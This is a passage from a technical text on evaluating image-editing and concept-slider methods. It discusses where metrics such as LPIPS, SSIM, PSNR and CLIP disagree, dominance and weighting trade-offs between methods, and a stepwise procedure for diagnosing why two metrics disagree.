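| PSNR (higher is better) | 26.2 | 29.7 |
| People: preserves the source better | 70% | 30% |

Three of the four automatic measures favour UniEdit-Flow, but people preferred the paper's editor, and with 50 comparisons that preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The disagreement may arise because LPIPS, SSIM and PSNR exclude the edited region. If an instruction asks for a hat and the editor also changes the person's face inside that region, people will notice the change, but it won't affect these three scores.

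A metric's formula sometimes shows what it will miss. *Inverse-and-Edit* edits a photograph by first converting it into starting noise, and training must ensure that the result is noise rather than a faint copy of the photograph. One term in the training loss compares the mean and covariance of the values with those of Gaussian noise. Moving the values to different positions changes neither statistic, so this term could miss the outline of a face left in the noise.

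The researchers therefore added a second term that averages the values in 8 × 8 blocks. The average of 64 independent noise values has a variance of 1/64, or about 0.016. Values in smooth areas of a leftover image don't cancel out this way, so they raise the variance above that level. Without the second term, directional CLIP fell from 0.154 to 0.142.

An evaluator can look for similar gaps by picking a change that might leave a score the same and making it on purpose. For example, adding glasses to every edited face shows whether the side-effect score responds to them.

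A single score can also rise while the image gets worse. Maiorca and colleagues trained a version of HyperTransport on images and then gave it text. Its CLIP score against the concept was 0.351, compared with 0.280 for the standard version, but its score against the original prompt fell from 0.416 to 0.237. The concept score alone would make this version look like a major improvement, even though the concept had apparently displaced much of the prompt's content.

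### Dominance and trade-offs

Sometimes we can rank two methods without a combined score. Method A dominates method B if it is at least as good on both target effect and preservation, and better on at least one. Any sensible combined score rises with target effect and falls with unwanted change, so A will score at least as high as B whatever the weights.

In eight of the ten possible pairs of the five slider methods, one method dominates the other on range and LPIPS. FreeSliders dominates the other four methods, and Concept Sliders and the text-embedding baseline each dominate Prompt-to-Prompt and Prompt Sliders. The other two pairs involve a trade-off. One of them is Concept Sliders and the text-embedding baseline, whose order changed with the constant in the formula. FreeSliders does not dominate on smoothness, but smoothness would need almost 60 times its present weight for Concept Sliders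 to come first. These results are averages over ten concepts at the chosen strengths and may not hold for a single concept, as the damaged car showed.

When neither method dominates, the weights decide. Maiorca and colleagues report CLIP scores on the DMD2 generator for several steering methods:

| Method | Match with concept | Match with original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT | 0.322 | 0.355 |
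| HyperTransport | 0.280 | 0.416 |
| LinEAS | 0.278 | 0.431 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.262 | 0.446 |
| No steering | 0.204 | 0.467 |

Each row has a lower concept score and a higher prompt score than the row above it, so no method in the table beats another on both. If the concept counts twice as much as the prompt, Linear-AcT is best. With equal weights, LinEAS leads by a negligible 0.001. If the prompt counts twice as much as the concept, asking for the concept in the prompt is best, and if the prompt counts three times as much, no steering is best. Two other methods, CAA and ITI, rank below Linear-AcT, HyperTransport and LinEAS under any weighting because each of those three beats them on both scores.

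HyperTransport does not rank first under any of these weightings. The main reason to use it is its speed, which a ranking that ignored time would not reflect. It prepares a new concept in about 0.26 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for LinEAS.

A published overall score fixes how much each metric counts. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) gives equal weight to four components: LPIPS (reversed so that higher is better), CLIP image similarity, question answering and SSIM. The editor Qwen-Image-Edit scores 0.615, 0.881, 0.818 and 0.391 on these, for an average of 0.676. An editor that scored 0.10 lower on question answering and 0.10 higher on SSIM would have the same average, although it would probably carry out fewer instructions. Even with equal weights, CLIP similarity may affect the ranking less than the other components, because it tends to be high even for photographs of different objects and so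 may vary less between editors.

Saying that slider A dominates slider B is a stronger claim when it covers the whole trade-off curve instead of a single strength, because A must then have a larger target effect at every level of unwanted change. In an invented example, ΔCLIP is 3 points for A and 2 for B at an LPIPS of 0.05, but 5 for A and 7 for B at 0.20. The curves cross, so A is better for retouching a portrait and B for inventing a new character, a difference that averaging over each curve would hide.

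*Inverse-and-Edit* reports that its curve dominates its rivals' results, but it varied the guidance scale for its own editor and ran each rival only at default settings. A rival's full curve might still cross the *Inverse-and-Edit* curve. The same limitation applies to Xu and colleagues' results, where contrastive retrieval dominated direct retrieval for nearly all SAEs on Nitro but involved a trade-off on the SANA teacher.

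### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two metrics disagree, it makes sense to start with the quickest checks. In an invented example, age slider A scores higher than slider B on ΔCLIP (5.0 versus 4.0), but B scores higher on an age estimator (14 years versus 9).

1. **Match the strengths.** A has an LPIPS of 0.14 and B has 0.08. Lowering A's strength until its LPIPS is also 0.08 reduces its ΔCLIP to 4.4 and its effect on estimated age to 7 years. The metrics still disagree, so unequal strength was not the whole explanation.

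2. **Score a null edit and a random edit.** The null edit should score zero on both measures, and if it doesn't, there is a fault in the pipeline or the formula. A random direction with an LPIPS of 0.08 adds 0.1 to the CLIP score and 1 year to estimated age. Had it added 6 years, the estimator would probably be reacting to damaged skin.

3. **Change the encoder.** With SigLIP 2 in place of CLIP, B has a small lead. A's advantage was therefore specific to CLIP, which would be unsurprising if its developers had used CLIP to choose the direction. Agreement between the encoders would have been weaker evidence, because encoders trained on similar data can make the same mistakes.

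4. **Inspect the disputed images.** The most informative pairs are those where CLIP reports a large change and the age estimator reports almost none. In A's images, the hair is greyer and people are wearing cardigans, but their faces have barely changed. A random sample of pairs shows whether this is typical.

5. **Ask raters the narrower question.** Showing only the face and asking "Which person looks older?" tests the claim that the slider changes facial age. If raters choose B for the face but A for the whole picture, both metrics were measuring something real, and A needs a label other than "age".
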